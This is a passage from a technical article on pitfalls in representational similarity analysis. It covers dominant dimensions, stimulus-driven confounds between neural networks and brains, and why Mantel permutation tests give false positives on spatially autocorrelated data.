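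In the worked example, removing the largest principal component from each system lowers the correlation from 0.68 to 0. With real data the result is harder to interpret, because one component can combine several features. If the animals in the test are mostly bigger than the tools, the first component may reflect both size and whether something is alive. Removing it would then also remove size differences among the animals, which the model and people might agree on.

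The right number of components to remove is also unclear. Lampinen and colleagues found that keeping two components preserved the easy feature perfectly but left the hard one at chance, and that recovering the hard one took at least four. Adding more easy features pushed the hard one into later components. A number that suits one model may therefore remove too much from another.

A second check is partial correlation. The researcher makes a third matrix, C, with 0 for every pair from the same category and 1 for every pair from different categories, and calculates how far A and B agree beyond what C predicts:

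$$r_{AB\cdot C}=\frac{r_{AB}-r_{AC}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AC}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}$$

In the example, A and B each have a correlation of 0.825 with C. The product of those two numbers is 0.68, which equals the correlation between A and B, so the partial correlation between A and B controlling for C is 0.

Controlling for category with a partial correlation can remove too much agreement if a finer feature correlates with category. Suppose the model and people both arrange items by how much they move on their own. Animals move and tools mostly don't, so controlling for category would remove much of that agreement. It can also remove too little. Suppose the items also include plants, and both the model and people place plants closer to animals than to tools. A matrix of zeros and ones that records only whether two items share a category misses this, so the partial correlation would count a broad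 distinction as fine-grained agreement. Using a separate matrix for each pair of categories avoids this.

The most direct check is to score within categories, by correlating only the distances between animals, then only those between tools, and averaging the results. In the example, this again gives 0. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) gives a similar case with 20 points in five classes. The classes have the same positions in both systems, but the points within each class are shuffled. The ordinary RSA score was 0.93, while a score limited to nearest neighbours was −0.16.

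Wu and Khosla then compared 16 language models with each other. On sentences from the web, the average correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs but only about 0.10 over pairs of close neighbours. This suggests that the models agree more on the broad layout than on the details, but part of the drop comes from how the pairs were chosen. Wu and Khosla kept a pair if its sentences were close neighbours in either model, so any pair that was far apart in one model had to be close in the other, which lowers the correlation. Two models with completely unrelated distances would score about −0.6 on very small neighbourhoods, so 0.10 reflects more agreement than it seems to. However, agreement was still lower for nearby sentences when they used weights that fell gradually with distance in both models, a method that would give unrelated models a score of 0.

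Choosing the groups by meaning or grammar, without looking at the distances, gave a different result. The average correlation was 0.50 among sentences with the same meaning, 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical form, and 0.48 across a varied set of sentences. This is the safer way to define categories when comparing models with people, because neither system's distances determine which pairs are included.

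Scoring within categories makes the correlation more sensitive to noise in the human judgements, because two animals usually differ less than an animal and a tool. A drop from 0.7 to 0.3 may partly reflect that noise, so the researcher needs a separate noise ceiling for the pairs within categories. This check also ignores real agreement across categories, such as when the model and people both place a robot dog closer to animals than they place a hammer.

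### Changing the weight of each dimension

A researcher can also reweight dimensions instead of removing them. Giving all 20 dimensions in the example the same variance reduces the correlation to 0.03, as in the first row of the table. But equal weights also amplify noise. Lampinen and colleagues point out that in their two-feature network all but two dimensions of the last layer must be irrelevant to the network's behaviour, so a score that ignored variance would introduce another large bias.

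The weights can also be fitted to the human data and tested on new items. Mehta and Bonner did this with brain scans, using each network's features to predict the response of every voxel. Networks trained on eight classes predicted the responses nearly as well as the network trained on 1,000, and those trained on 32 matched it. Some of the networks trained on few classes had outscored the 1,000-class network on ordinary RSA, so part of their advantage there came from the size of their dimensions. But a fitted score measures what someone could extract from a model, so it could be high for a feature that barely affects which items are close together in the model itself.

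*Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) recommends splitting the similarity matrix into separate dimensions and testing each one. In the paper's simulations, RSA often missed features that contributed little variance, while the factorization method still found them. The simulations favour the method because their data were built from the kind of non-negative dimensions it is designed to find, but testing dimensions separately does at least identify what the two systems have in common.

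### When the dominant dimension is a real concept

One objection to all these checks is that the dominant dimension may be exactly what the model and people share. Mehta and Bonner cite evidence that the difference between living and non-living things is one of the main distinctions by which high-level visual cortex is organised, and that young children make broad distinctions like this one well before they can identify specific kinds of objects. Controlling for this difference and then reporting that the model has little in common with people would be as wrong as ignoring it. Lampinen and colleagues make much the same point about their networks. The easy feature affected the networks' behaviour, and networks that shared it looked alike because part of what they computed was the same.

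It is a mistake to claim more from a high score than its dominant dimension supports. In the worked example, the score of 0.68 is good evidence that both systems separate animals from tools, provided that the dimension is the same feature in both, which matching distances can't guarantee. The score provides no evidence that the systems agree on which animals are alike. Similarly, a model could score well on emotion words mainly by separating pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. To claim that the model shares people's concepts of fear and anger, a researcher has to show that it also agrees with people about the differences among unpleasant emotions.

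## How the choice of test items can make different systems look alike

Two systems can separate the same items by different features. Suppose one system arranges objects only by how glossy they are, and another only by how round they are. These ratings, from 0 to 10, are invented:

| Object | Gloss | Roundness |
|---|---|---|
| Light bulb | 9 | 8 |
| Balloon | 8 | 9 |
| Dog | 2 | 2 |
| Sheep | 1 | 3 |

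In each system, the distance between two objects is the difference between their ratings, so the light bulb and the dog are 7 apart in gloss and 6 apart in roundness. Across all six pairs, the two sets of distances correlate at 0.90. Neither system has any information about the other's feature, but the distances correlate because the two glossy objects happen to be the two round ones.

Dujmović and colleagues, who give a similar example, call this a second-order confound, which is a feature whose distances between items happen to match those of another feature. This can happen even when one feature decreases as the other increases. If every roundness rating r became 10 − r, the glossy objects would be the flat ones, but the distances and the score would stay the same.

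If we keep the light bulb but replace the other objects with a knife (gloss 9, roundness 1), a ball of wool (gloss 1, roundness 9) and a twig (gloss 1, roundness 1), the correlation falls to −0.49, even though neither system has changed. It is this far below zero only because there are so few objects. With ten of each of these four kinds, it would be about 0.01.

Dujmović and colleagues name two effects of the choice of test items. In the mimic effect, systems that encode different features, or transform their inputs differently, get a high alignment score because of the items chosen. In the modulation effect, the score for the same two systems changes when the items change.

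The choice of words in a test list can make different systems look alike. Suppose the list consists of common concrete nouns, such as "chair" and "apple", and rare abstract ones, such as "probity" and "torpor". A model that arranged the words only by how often they occur would produce an arrangement similar to that of people who arranged them by how concrete they are.

### Two transformations of the same points

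In the first of four studies, Dujmović and colleagues compared two systems whose formulas they knew exactly. Both systems received points in a plane. Each had a kernel, a formula that gives the inner product of two items' representations directly from the inputs. One was the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$\kappa(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

One kernel depends only on the Euclidean distance between the inputs, and the representations it implies have infinitely many dimensions. The other is the cosine of the angle between the inputs, which places every point on a circle of radius 1.

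The two kernels agreed on birds and bicycles but not on dogs and aeroplanes because of where the clusters were. The birds and bicycles were 100 points around the centres (1, 8) and (8, 1), and the dogs and aeroplanes were 100 points around (1, 1) and (8, 8). Both pairs of centres are 9.9 apart, so the RBF kernel separates the clusters in both sets. The cosine between the centres is 0.25 for birds and bicycles, but 1 for dogs and aeroplanes, whose centres lie in the same direction from the origin. The cosine kernel therefore separates birds from bicycles but can't distinguish the centres of the dog and aeroplane clusters.

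This study shows only that the effects are possible, because the researchers chose the clusters to produce them. Both systems also used the same two input numbers and differed only in how they transformed them.

### Networks that rely on a single pixel

The second study used image classifiers that relied on different features. Dujmović and colleagues took VGG-16, an image network trained on a large collection of photographs, and trained it further on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They measured the typical distance between each pair of categories in the network's last convolutional layer. They then searched for ten positions in the image plane, one per category, whose distances had a rank correlation of over 0.90 with the network's distances. If ships were near aeroplanes in the network, their positions in the image plane were also close together.

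They then altered one pixel in every photograph, at the position assigned to its category, and trained new networks on the altered photographs. These networks learned to use the pixel and ignore the rest of the picture. They classified altered photographs perfectly but performed near chance when the pixel was missing. The normal network did equally well with and without the pixel.

The RSA score between the pixel networks and the normal network was low on unaltered test photographs, but on altered ones it came close to the noise ceiling and was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks.

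Dujmović and colleagues also trained networks on photographs with added pixels, placed so that the distances between their positions were either unrelated or inversely related to the normal network's distances. These networks classified the altered photographs just as well, but their RSA scores were much lower. A pixel whose position is fixed for each category is an ordinary confound, because a network can use it to identify the category. It raises the RSA score only if the distances between the positions also mirror the other system's distances, which makes it a second-order confound.

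The lower scores also help to rule out features left over from earlier training as an explanation. All the networks in this study started from the same earlier training, so the pixel networks might have kept some of the normal network's features. But the networks with unrelated pixel positions had the same start, and their scores were low.

The choice of photographs probably helped the pixel networks. Photographs within a CIFAR-10 category vary a lot, so for the RSA the researchers kept only the five in each category that produced the most typical activity. This gave more weight in the matrix to differences between categories, which are exactly what the pixel encodes.

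### Matching monkey and human visual cortex

For the third study, Dujmović and colleagues used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories, including faces, fruits and chairs. They replaced the single pixel with a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels, because it was hard to train the networks to use one pixel with so few images. They also trained the patch networks from scratch, without pretraining on photographs.

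When the patch positions mirrored the distances in macaque cortex, the patch networks matched the cortex about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs. The supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* reports no significant difference (p = 0.38). When the comparison used distances between individual images instead of categories, the patch networks scored higher than the photograph-trained networks. When the patch positions were unrelated to the cortical distances, the scores were significantly lower.

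In both of these studies, the researchers fitted the confound to the system they wanted to match. Eight positions in a plane have 16 coordinates. Shifting, rotating or enlarging the whole arrangement doesn't affect the order of the distances, which leaves 12 adjustable numbers for matching 28 distances. Real photographs are unlikely to contain a feature that matches a monkey's brain this closely.

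The fourth study used 92 test images for which earlier work had found a striking match between human and macaque cortex. The images fall into six categories: human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, natural objects and artificial objects. The researchers placed a pixel for each category by hand, following only the category hierarchy, without using the brain data. In one arrangement, the pixels for inanimate things were near the top of the image and those for living things near the bottom, with humans on the left and animals on the right.

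Networks trained on these pixels matched human inferior temporal cortex about as well as normally trained networks did (p = 0.65 for the difference, averaged over five arrangements). Networks trained on randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower.

This result makes the mimic effect much more plausible in ordinary datasets, because many features follow the category hierarchy. Dogs and cats are more alike than dogs and ships in shape, but also in colour and texture. A system that encodes only texture and a system that encodes only shape will therefore both place dogs near cats and far from ships. (The hierarchy also makes the items dependent on one another, which matters for the significance test.)

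Scoring within categories would probably expose the pixel networks, because the pixel is the same for every human face and can't indicate which faces are alike. It might not expose a system that uses texture, since animals with similar shapes often have similar coats.

### Evidence from real datasets

Dujmović and colleagues call the mistake of inferring a shared mechanism from a high score "not just possible but also probable", but they acknowledge that their simulations can't show whether such confounds are present in existing datasets or account for published results. A shorter workshop version, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), argues that the confounds probably do exist in the datasets researchers use, mainly because image networks with high scores often fail to reproduce the results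 of psychology experiments. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) makes that wider case. However, a network could fail those experiments for other reasons, so establishing a confound requires finding one and removing it.

Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, did this with the same macaque recordings. The recordings are part of Brain-Score, a benchmark meant to measure how well networks model object recognition. It ranks networks by how well a linear regression on their activations predicts brain activity. The macaques were shown images of objects in various poses on random backgrounds.

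Malhotra and Bowers fitted the regression and then tested it on 168 pairs of images, each pair showing the same object in the same pose on two backgrounds. The networks received either the image the monkey saw or one with the same object on a different background. When the backgrounds differed, the networks explained less than half as much of the variance in neural responses. Much of the apparent similarity in how the networks and the monkey represented objects therefore came from the backgrounds.

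The score here came from regression, not RSA, but the experiment still shows that a real confound can account for a large part of a published measure. Changing the background could harm the predictions only if the monkeys' neurons also responded to it. The networks and the monkeys therefore shared a feature, though not the one the benchmark was designed to measure, so this isn't quite a mimic effect. Loke, Seijdel and colleagues (2023), in *Human visual cortex and deep convolutional neural network care deeply about object background*, likewise report that backgrounds matter to both networks and people. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) attributes the match between networks and human vision to texture, which would also be a shared feature, though a different one from shape.

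Two papers offer more direct evidence that the choice of stimuli changes measured similarity. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* cites work by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam in which the correlation between networks and human visual cortex ranged from near the noise ceiling to zero, depending on the images. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) uses a measure for single stimuli to select sets that change how well vision models agree with language models.

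A high score can fall when the items change even if it did not come from a mimic effect. Two systems might share one feature and differ on all the others, and so agree on any set of items that varies mainly in the shared feature. The high score then describes the systems only on that kind of item. This matters even to someone who thinks a concept consists in its relations to other concepts, because relations that match among one set of items may not match among another.

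### Why cross-validation does not help

Cross-validation fits a model to some of the items and tests it on the rest, to check whether the fit works only for the items used to make it. It does not detect a second-order confound, because the remaining items contain the confound too. The pixel networks in the second study got their near-ceiling scores on photographs not used in training, and those photographs had the pixel in the same places.

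Brain-Score has a similar safeguard. Its training and test images show the same objects on different backgrounds, but background features still drove the predictions.

Adding more items from the same source doesn't separate systems that encode different but correlated features. Schütt and colleagues provide methods for generalising a result, but only to new items from the same population. If glossy objects in that population are usually round, a system that encodes gloss will keep looking similar to one that encodes roundness, however many objects the researcher adds. A permutation test can't detect the problem because the two systems' dissimilarity matrices really are correlated.

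### Removing a confound by regression

If the researcher can name and measure the confound, a partial correlation can control for it. *Compositionality in the semantic network* uses this method to study how the brain combines the meanings of words. For each of four brain regions, it correlates the region's dissimilarity matrix with each theory's matrix, while controlling for the matrices of several baseline models.

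The control is only as good as the measurement of the confound. Suppose two systems agree only because each has a correlation of 0.9 with some feature's distances, which gives them a correlation of 0.81 with each other. The researcher suspects the right feature, but measures it imperfectly, so that the control matrix has a correlation of 0.8 with the true distances. If the measurement errors are unrelated to the two systems, each system has a correlation of 0.72 with the control matrix, and the partial correlation is

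$$\frac{0.81-0.72^2}{1-0.72^2}\approx 0.61.$$

The remaining score of 0.61 is about three quarters of the original, although the systems share nothing beyond the confound. A researcher could easily mistake it for evidence of a deeper match.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, propose a correction that doesn't require the researcher to name a particular feature. It removes the similarity of the raw inputs. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activity in the early layers of almost any network, even one with random weights. The corrected similarity table is

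$$dK=K-\hat{\alpha}K^0$$

where K is the table of similarities between items inside the network, K⁰ is the same kind of table computed from the raw inputs, and α̂ is the number that makes the remainder as small as possible in the least-squares sense. The researcher corrects both networks' tables and then compares what is left.

Cui and colleagues demonstrated the correction on the first layer of ResNet-18, an image network, using 20 photographs. They made two random networks by adding large amounts of noise to the weights of a trained one. They also compared the trained network with a version they had trained further on CIFAR-10.

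| Networks compared | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Two random networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| A trained network and its further-trained version | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Before the correction, the random networks appeared to be more alike than the two related ones.

The correction helped less in later layers. Cui and colleagues compared an ImageNet-trained network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many of these pairs scored as more alike than random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, none or 28% of the pairs did under ordinary CKA, depending on how the random networks were made, while all of them did under corrected CKA. In the last two blocks, no pairs did under either measure. Corrected RSA already failed in the fourth block. The correction assumes that input similarity has a simple additive effect on similarity inside the network, which may not hold in deeper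 layers. Another possible reason is that the networks had learned different categories and really did differ there.

The correction also helped with a language model. Cui and colleagues trained copies of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, on data in four languages. They expected a copy to stay closer to the original the more its language resembled English. The rank correlation between CKA and language similarity was −0.36 before the correction and 0.92 after it.

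However, the correction would probably not have worked for the single-pixel networks. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixels, so altering one barely changes the distances between the raw images, and subtracting those distances would leave the confound almost untouched. Similarity in the input is also not always a confound, since people too may judge two objects alike because they look alike.

### Choosing items that separate the hypotheses

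A more direct remedy is to choose items on which the competing explanations disagree, such as the knife and the ball of wool. The researcher can check this before collecting data by making a dissimilarity matrix for each explanation and correlating the matrices. For the light bulb, balloon, dog and sheep, the matrices for gloss and roundness correlate at 0.90, so almost any result that supported one explanation would support the other.

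Dujmović and colleagues recommend using RSA with matrices derived from theories, and stress that they are criticizing the inferences people draw from RSA, not the method itself. When a matrix comes from a theory, for example that a brain region responds to differences in brightness, the researcher knows what it contains and can compare it with a rival. A matrix from a brain or a large network could reflect any number of features. So could most matrices of human similarity judgements, because people aren't told which features to use. A theory-derived matrix can still match a system for the wrong reason, but the researcher can then build a matrix for the suspected feature and find items on which the two matrices differ.

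Kriegeskorte, one of RSA's developers, took a similar approach with Golan and Raju when they designed "controversial stimuli", images for which different models make conflicting predictions. Dujmović and colleagues suggest using these images to test similarity structures. Prince (2025) proposes a stricter test for models of single recording sites, which fits a network layer to a site and then uses the fit to create test stimuli. Prince was responding to evidence that flexible fitting lets networks predict brain activity well even when some of their features are misaligned with the brain's.

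A simpler approach is to leave out items known to make agreement easy. Diaz and Alvarez (2025) compared image networks with brain scans using 72 inanimate objects, so a network couldn't score well just by separating living things from the rest.

Controlled items can only rule out explanations that someone has thought of. Photographs have so many features that a researcher can't vary them all independently, and Dujmović and colleagues say that finding the confounds in such images is a real challenge. Word lists are easier to control, because researchers can look up how common each word is and how concrete people consider it. Adding common abstract words such as "time" and rare concrete ones such as "trowel" would distinguish a model that arranges words by frequency from people who arrange them by concreteness. If the alignment score stayed high, frequency alone could not explain it, but another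 feature correlated with concreteness in the new list still could.

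## Why the Mantel test fails on spatially autocorrelated data

A permutation test should limit how often a researcher mistakes a chance match between two dissimilarity matrices for a real one, even though it can't detect a confound. On map data, it often fails to do this. For example, the elevation of a site and the frequency of a gene among the animals there may be unrelated, but if both change gradually across the map, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% can have an actual rate of 30% or 40%.

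### From disease clusters to landscape genetics

The permutation test in RSA comes from a 1967 paper by Nathan Mantel. His goal, as Guillot (2012), in *On the simple and partial Mantel tests with spatial data*, quotes it, was "identifying subtle time-space clustering of disease, as may be occurring in leukemia". If a disease spreads from one person to another, cases that are near each other in space should also tend to be near each other in time. Mantel measured the distance between every two cases in space and in time, multiplied the two distances, and added up the products:

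$$Z=\sum_{i<j}D^x_{ij}D^y_{ij}$$

The Mantel test gets its p-value by shuffling, as RSA does, and here it shuffles the dates across the places (Northern Kentucky University, *Mantel's method*). Shuffling rearranges the distances in one matrix without changing their average or spread, so Mantel's statistic Z gives the same p-value as Pearson's correlation between the matrices.

Mantel wrote that his method was general, and Robert Sokal repeated this in a 1979 paper on geographic variation. Diniz-Filho (2013) identifies that paper as the first use of the test in population genetics. Guillot and Rousset (2011) point out in *Dismantling the Mantel tests* that neither Mantel nor Sokal stated the null hypothesis explicitly. Ecologists liked the test because it reduces many variables to one number and seems to make no assumptions about their distribution. It also works on quantities that are defined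 only for pairs, such as the effort an animal needs to get from one place to another.

By 2012, Mantel's paper had at least 5,000 citations. In his talk that year, Guillot quoted a journal editor who told authors to ignore a referee's doubts about Mantel tests because the tests were "so widely used" in landscape genetics.

A typical study in that field tests whether genetic differences between populations correlate with differences in their environment. Animals and plants mostly breed with others nearby, so neighbouring populations are genetically similar. Neighbouring sites also have similar temperatures and elevations. Genetics and environment are therefore both spatially autocorrelated, and they might appear related only because both vary smoothly over the same area.

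In 1986, Smouse, Long and Sokal proposed the partial Mantel test to deal with this. Its statistic is the partial correlation between the genetic and environmental distances, controlling for a third matrix, usually of geographic distances. This amounts to subtracting from the genetic and environmental matrices what a straight-line relationship with geographic distance predicts, then correlating what remains. The shuffling is the same as in the simple test. Many ecologists came to regard the partial test as the safe version.

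### What shuffling assumes

Shuffling is valid if the sites are exchangeable, meaning that when the two variables are unrelated, every reordering of a variable's values is as probable as the observed order. Spatially autocorrelated values violate this condition because they resemble their neighbours, unlike independent draws from a single distribution.

Suppose an ecologist visits ten sites on each of four islands. Two islands are wet and two are dry. The beetles are dark on two islands and pale on the other two, for reasons unrelated to rain. Four islands can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so the divisions by rainfall and colour have a one in three chance of coinciding.

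If the divisions coincide, the two distance matrices match perfectly. The Mantel test then shuffles the beetle colours among the 40 sites. There are about 138 billion ways to assign 20 dark and 20 pale colours to the sites, and only two of them give a perfect match, so the p-value is practically zero. If the divisions don't coincide, the correlation is slightly negative and not significant. The test therefore gives a false positive whenever the divisions coincide, which is a third of the time.

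The shuffled datasets have dark and pale beetles living side by side on every island, which never happens in the real data. The study's 40 sites amount to only four independent cases, one per island. If the ecologist moves whole islands instead, a third of the arrangements match perfectly and the p-value is 1/3, as it should be.

### Two unrelated maps

Guillot and Rousset measured the problem with simulated maps. They generated each variable as a Gaussian random field, a random surface on which the values at any set of sites have a joint normal distribution. The covariance between two sites a distance h apart was

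$$\exp(-h/\kappa)$$

where κ sets how far the autocorrelation reaches. The map was a square with sides of length 1.

| Distance between sites | Correlation at κ = 0.3 | Correlation at κ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The simulations used κ values of 0, 0.3 and 0.7, with 50 or 200 sites placed irregularly on the map. Each setting had 200 datasets of two independent surfaces, and each test used 10,000 permutations. Because the surfaces were independent, every significant result was a false positive.

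Without autocorrelation, both the simple and partial Mantel tests worked as intended. With κ at 0.7 and 50 sites, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% gave false positives 25% to 40% of the time. With 200 sites, the rate rose as high as 55%. Four variants of the partial test, which differ in what they shuffle, gave indistinguishable results.

Guillot and Rousset also tried maps with a linear trend, such as temperature changing steadily with distance from the sea. The partial test corrected for the trend when it was the only spatial structure, but not once they added autocorrelation.

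A scale of 0.7 is extreme, since even sites at opposite edges of the map remain correlated. Guillot and Rousset therefore repeated the exercise with a design from a real study of *Loa loa*, a parasitic worm, in Cameroon. They took the real elevations of the study's 196 sites, in an area of 500 by 500 kilometres, and simulated a second variable with the same autocorrelation as the infection rates but no connection to elevation. The partial Mantel test found a significant relationship in 27.5% of 200 simulations.

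The scale of the autocorrelation here was much shorter relative to the map. It was 0.7 degrees (roughly 78 kilometres), less than a sixth of the area's width. So the false positives don't depend on autocorrelation that extends across the whole map.

### Why the shuffled correlations vary too little

The cause is easiest to see with an ordinary covariance between two variables measured at the same n sites. Mrkvička, Dvořák and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the random shift approach for testing in spatial statistics*, show that if the variables are independent of each other but autocorrelated, the variance of their sample covariance is approximately

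$$\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}C_x(i,j)\,C_y(i,j)$$

where C<sub>x</sub>(i, j) is the covariance between the values of x at sites i and j. If both variables have a variance of 1, the terms in which i and j are the same site add up to about 1/n. For independent sites, that is the whole variance. Autocorrelation adds a positive term for every pair of nearby sites, so chance alone produces large covariances, both positive and negative, more often.

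Shuffling x removes these extra terms because it gives neighbouring sites values from anywhere on the map. The shuffled covariances therefore cluster too tightly around zero, so an ordinary result from two smooth maps looks exceptional. Guillot and Rousset write that the shuffle "breaks the spatial structure" of x as well as any link between the two variables.

This happens only when both variables are autocorrelated. If y has no autocorrelation, C<sub>y</sub>(i, j) is zero for every pair of different sites, so the extra terms vanish whether or not the researcher shuffles x.

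The effective sample size measures the loss of information as the number of independent sites whose correlations would vary by the same amount. At κ = 0.3, 50 sites on the unit square have an effective sample size of about 15. Testing the ordinary correlation as if all 50 were independent would give a significant result about 30% of the time.

Correlating distances instead of values adds another error, because both sets of distances tend to grow with geographic distance. For example, distant sites often differ more in both elevation and genes than nearby sites do. The simple Mantel correlation between two unrelated maps is therefore above zero on average, but the correlations from shuffled data are centred on zero.

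For squared distances, the size of this shift is easy to estimate. Let u be 1 minus the correlation between two sites, so that u is near 0 for neighbours and near 1 for distant sites. If each matrix combines p independent variables with a variance of 1, the average squared distance between two sites is 2pu, and its variance around that average is 8pu². The average correlation between the two matrices is then roughly

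$$\frac{p\,\mathrm{Var}(u)}{p\,\mathrm{Var}(u)+2\,\overline{u^2}}$$

where Var(u) is the variance of u over all pairs of sites and the bar denotes an average over them. At κ = 0.3 on the unit square, this gives about 0.03 with one variable in each matrix, 0.13 with five and 0.23 with ten. Adding variables averages out the accidental differences between sites and leaves the effect of geographic distance, which both matrices have in common.

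In *Testing the Mantel statistic with a spatially-constrained permutation procedure*, Crabot, Clappe and colleagues (2019) also found that the average Mantel correlation and the false positive rate increased with the number of variables in simulations with one, five and ten variables. They attribute this to the greater variety of spatial patterns, which offers more chances for a spurious match.

### Why controlling for distance is not enough

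The partial Mantel test mostly removes the upward shift. Guillot and Rousset found an average partial correlation of only 0.005 in the 50-site condition where the test performed worst. But the correlations still varied far more across pairs of maps than those computed after shuffling, so many counted as significant.

Average correlations alone don't show how often the test gives false positives. Cushman and Landguth (2010) simulated genetic data on a landscape and concluded that the partial Mantel test was not prone to false positives. Guillot and Rousset object that that study reported only averages over 100 simulations and used a single landscape throughout.

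The partial test uses a straight line to predict how different two sites are from the distance between them, but the relationship on real maps is more complicated. On a map with one hill in the middle, two sites on opposite slopes are far apart but may have the same elevation, while a site at the top and one halfway down are close together but differ a lot. Subtracting the line's prediction therefore leaves the hill's spatial pattern in the data. Shuffling destroys that pattern, so the spread of the shuffled results is too small, for the same reason as in the simple test.

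The simple Mantel test is valid for some questions, such as whether genetic differences increase with geographic distance. Here one matrix contains the fixed locations of the sites, and the null hypothesis is that the genetic data have no spatial structure. Shuffling creates such data, so Guillot and Rousset accept the test, provided that the genetic variable behaves the same way across the map. On the same condition, they accept it for two variables if at least one has no autocorrelation, but they doubt that this second case is common in evolutionary biology.

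### The dispute over what the test is for

In a 2010 review, Pierre Legendre and Marie-Josée Fortin wrote that permutation tests of this kind, including Mantel tests, "all have correct levels of type I error". They relied on simulations Legendre published with two colleagues in 2005. Guillot and Rousset suspect that those simulated data either had no autocorrelation or had it only over distances much smaller than the study area, and in either case the test would have worked.

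Legendre and Fortin also advised restricting the Mantel test to hypotheses that can be stated solely in terms of distances. Guillot and Rousset thought this advice gave researchers an excuse to keep using the test. They argued that a hypothesis concerns how the values at the sites arise, and that a distance matrix is only one way to represent those values.

The positions had moved closer by the time Legendre, Fortin and Borcard published *Should the Mantel test be used in spatial analysis?* (2015). They call it incorrect to use the Mantel test to detect spatial structure or control for it. They also show that regression on geographic distances leaves spatial structure in the data, the reason Guillot and Rousset gave for the partial test's failure. The Molecular Ecologist's *Should we use Mantel tests in molecular ecology?* summed up the message as advice to stop using them.

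However, Legendre and colleagues put more weight on another objection. They say the Mantel test's null hypothesis is that the values in two dissimilarity matrices are unrelated, which is different from two variables being independent. They also found that the test was always less likely to detect a real spatial pattern than distance-based Moran's eigenvector maps, a method that regresses the data themselves on a set of map patterns, from broad to fine. They conclude that researchers should use the Mantel test only for questions that concern the dissimilarities and do not derive from questions about the underlying data.

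Whether a significant result is an error depends on the null hypothesis. Even when two smooth maps are unrelated, their distances are correlated because both grow with geographic distance. A researcher testing only for that correlation could count some of Guillot and Rousset's significant results as correct. But a biologist who tests genes against elevation usually wants to know whether elevation matters. Changing the null hypothesis also doesn't fix the spread, because the shuffled sites are non-exchangeable under either hypothesis.

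Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos (2023), in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods*, defend the test for questions about distances. They varied the scale of autocorrelation in each of the two variables separately, from 0 to 1, and ran 200 simulations for each combination, using the same kind of random field as Guillot and Rousset. When only one variable was autocorrelated, the false positive rate stayed below 5%. When both had a scale above about 0.2, the rate was significantly higher than 5%, and at a scale of 1 it reached about 40% for the simple test and 30% for the partial test. The rate for multiple regression on distance matrices, which allows several explanatory matrices, reached about 55% at a scale of 0.7.

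They also measured the test's power, the probability that it detects a real relationship. In one set of simulations, they gave two variables a correlation of 0.5 and then computed distances from them. In the other, they gave the distances themselves a correlation of 0.5.

| Objects | Mantel correlation, from correlated values | Power | Mantel correlation, from correlated distances | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
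| 10 | 0.08 | 15% | 0.46 | 92% |
| 25 | 0.14 | 47% | 0.47 | 100% |
| 50 | 0.16 | 81% | 0.48 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 98% | 0.48 | 100% |

Quilodrán and colleagues conclude that the test lacks power only when researchers convert values into distances without changing their hypothesis. But their comparison exaggerates the difference in power. With 25 objects, the first method draws 25 correlated pairs of numbers, while the second draws 300, one for each pair of objects. The second method therefore has 12 times as much data, and it omits the dependence between distances that share an object.

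Their own genetic simulations show that the Mantel test can produce too many false positives even when the hypothesis is purely about distances. They simulated two unrelated species, each with 12 populations in a line, for 100 generations. They compared the species by F<sub>ST</sub>, which is defined only for pairs of populations and measures how far the two have diverged genetically. When both species could migrate between neighbouring populations, the test wrongly linked them too often, but this did not happen when only one or neither could migrate.

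### Why more sites made the test worse in one study and better in another

Guillot and Rousset found more false positives with 200 sites than with 50. Crabot and colleagues compared 100, 225 and 400 sites and found that both the false positive rate and the average correlation between unrelated matrices fell as sites were added. Both teams defined false positives the same way, but they held different things constant.

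In Guillot and Rousset's simulations, the autocorrelation had a fixed range on a map of fixed size, so adding sites gave each site more neighbours within that range. By the variance formula with κ = 0.3, going from 50 sites to 200 raises the effective sample size for an ordinary correlation only from about 15 to 18, and adding more sites to the same map could not raise it above about 19. But the spread of the shuffled correlations keeps shrinking as if all the sites were independent. The false positive rate of a test that treated the sites as independent would therefore rise from about 30% at 50 sites to about 57% at 200.

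Crabot and colleagues generated autocorrelation differently, by linking neighbouring sites in a network and making each site's value depend partly on its neighbours' values. As they added sites, the strength of this dependence stayed the same but neighbours were closer together, so each site was correlated with others over a smaller part of the map. Each site still had about as many correlated neighbours, but the map contained more nearly independent regions.

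Mrkvička and colleagues prove that the variance of the covariance between two independent maps falls in proportion to 1/n if autocorrelation stops at some distance and no site has more than a fixed number of others within that distance. Crabot and colleagues' design roughly meets this condition, since correlations fade quickly along the network, but Guillot and Rousset's violates it.

The result that applies to a field study depends on how the ecologist adds sites. If she samples the same valley more densely, her study resembles Guillot and Rousset's design, because the new sites don't change how gradually elevation varies. Adding sites in other valleys provides independent information.

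### Permutations that keep the spatial structure

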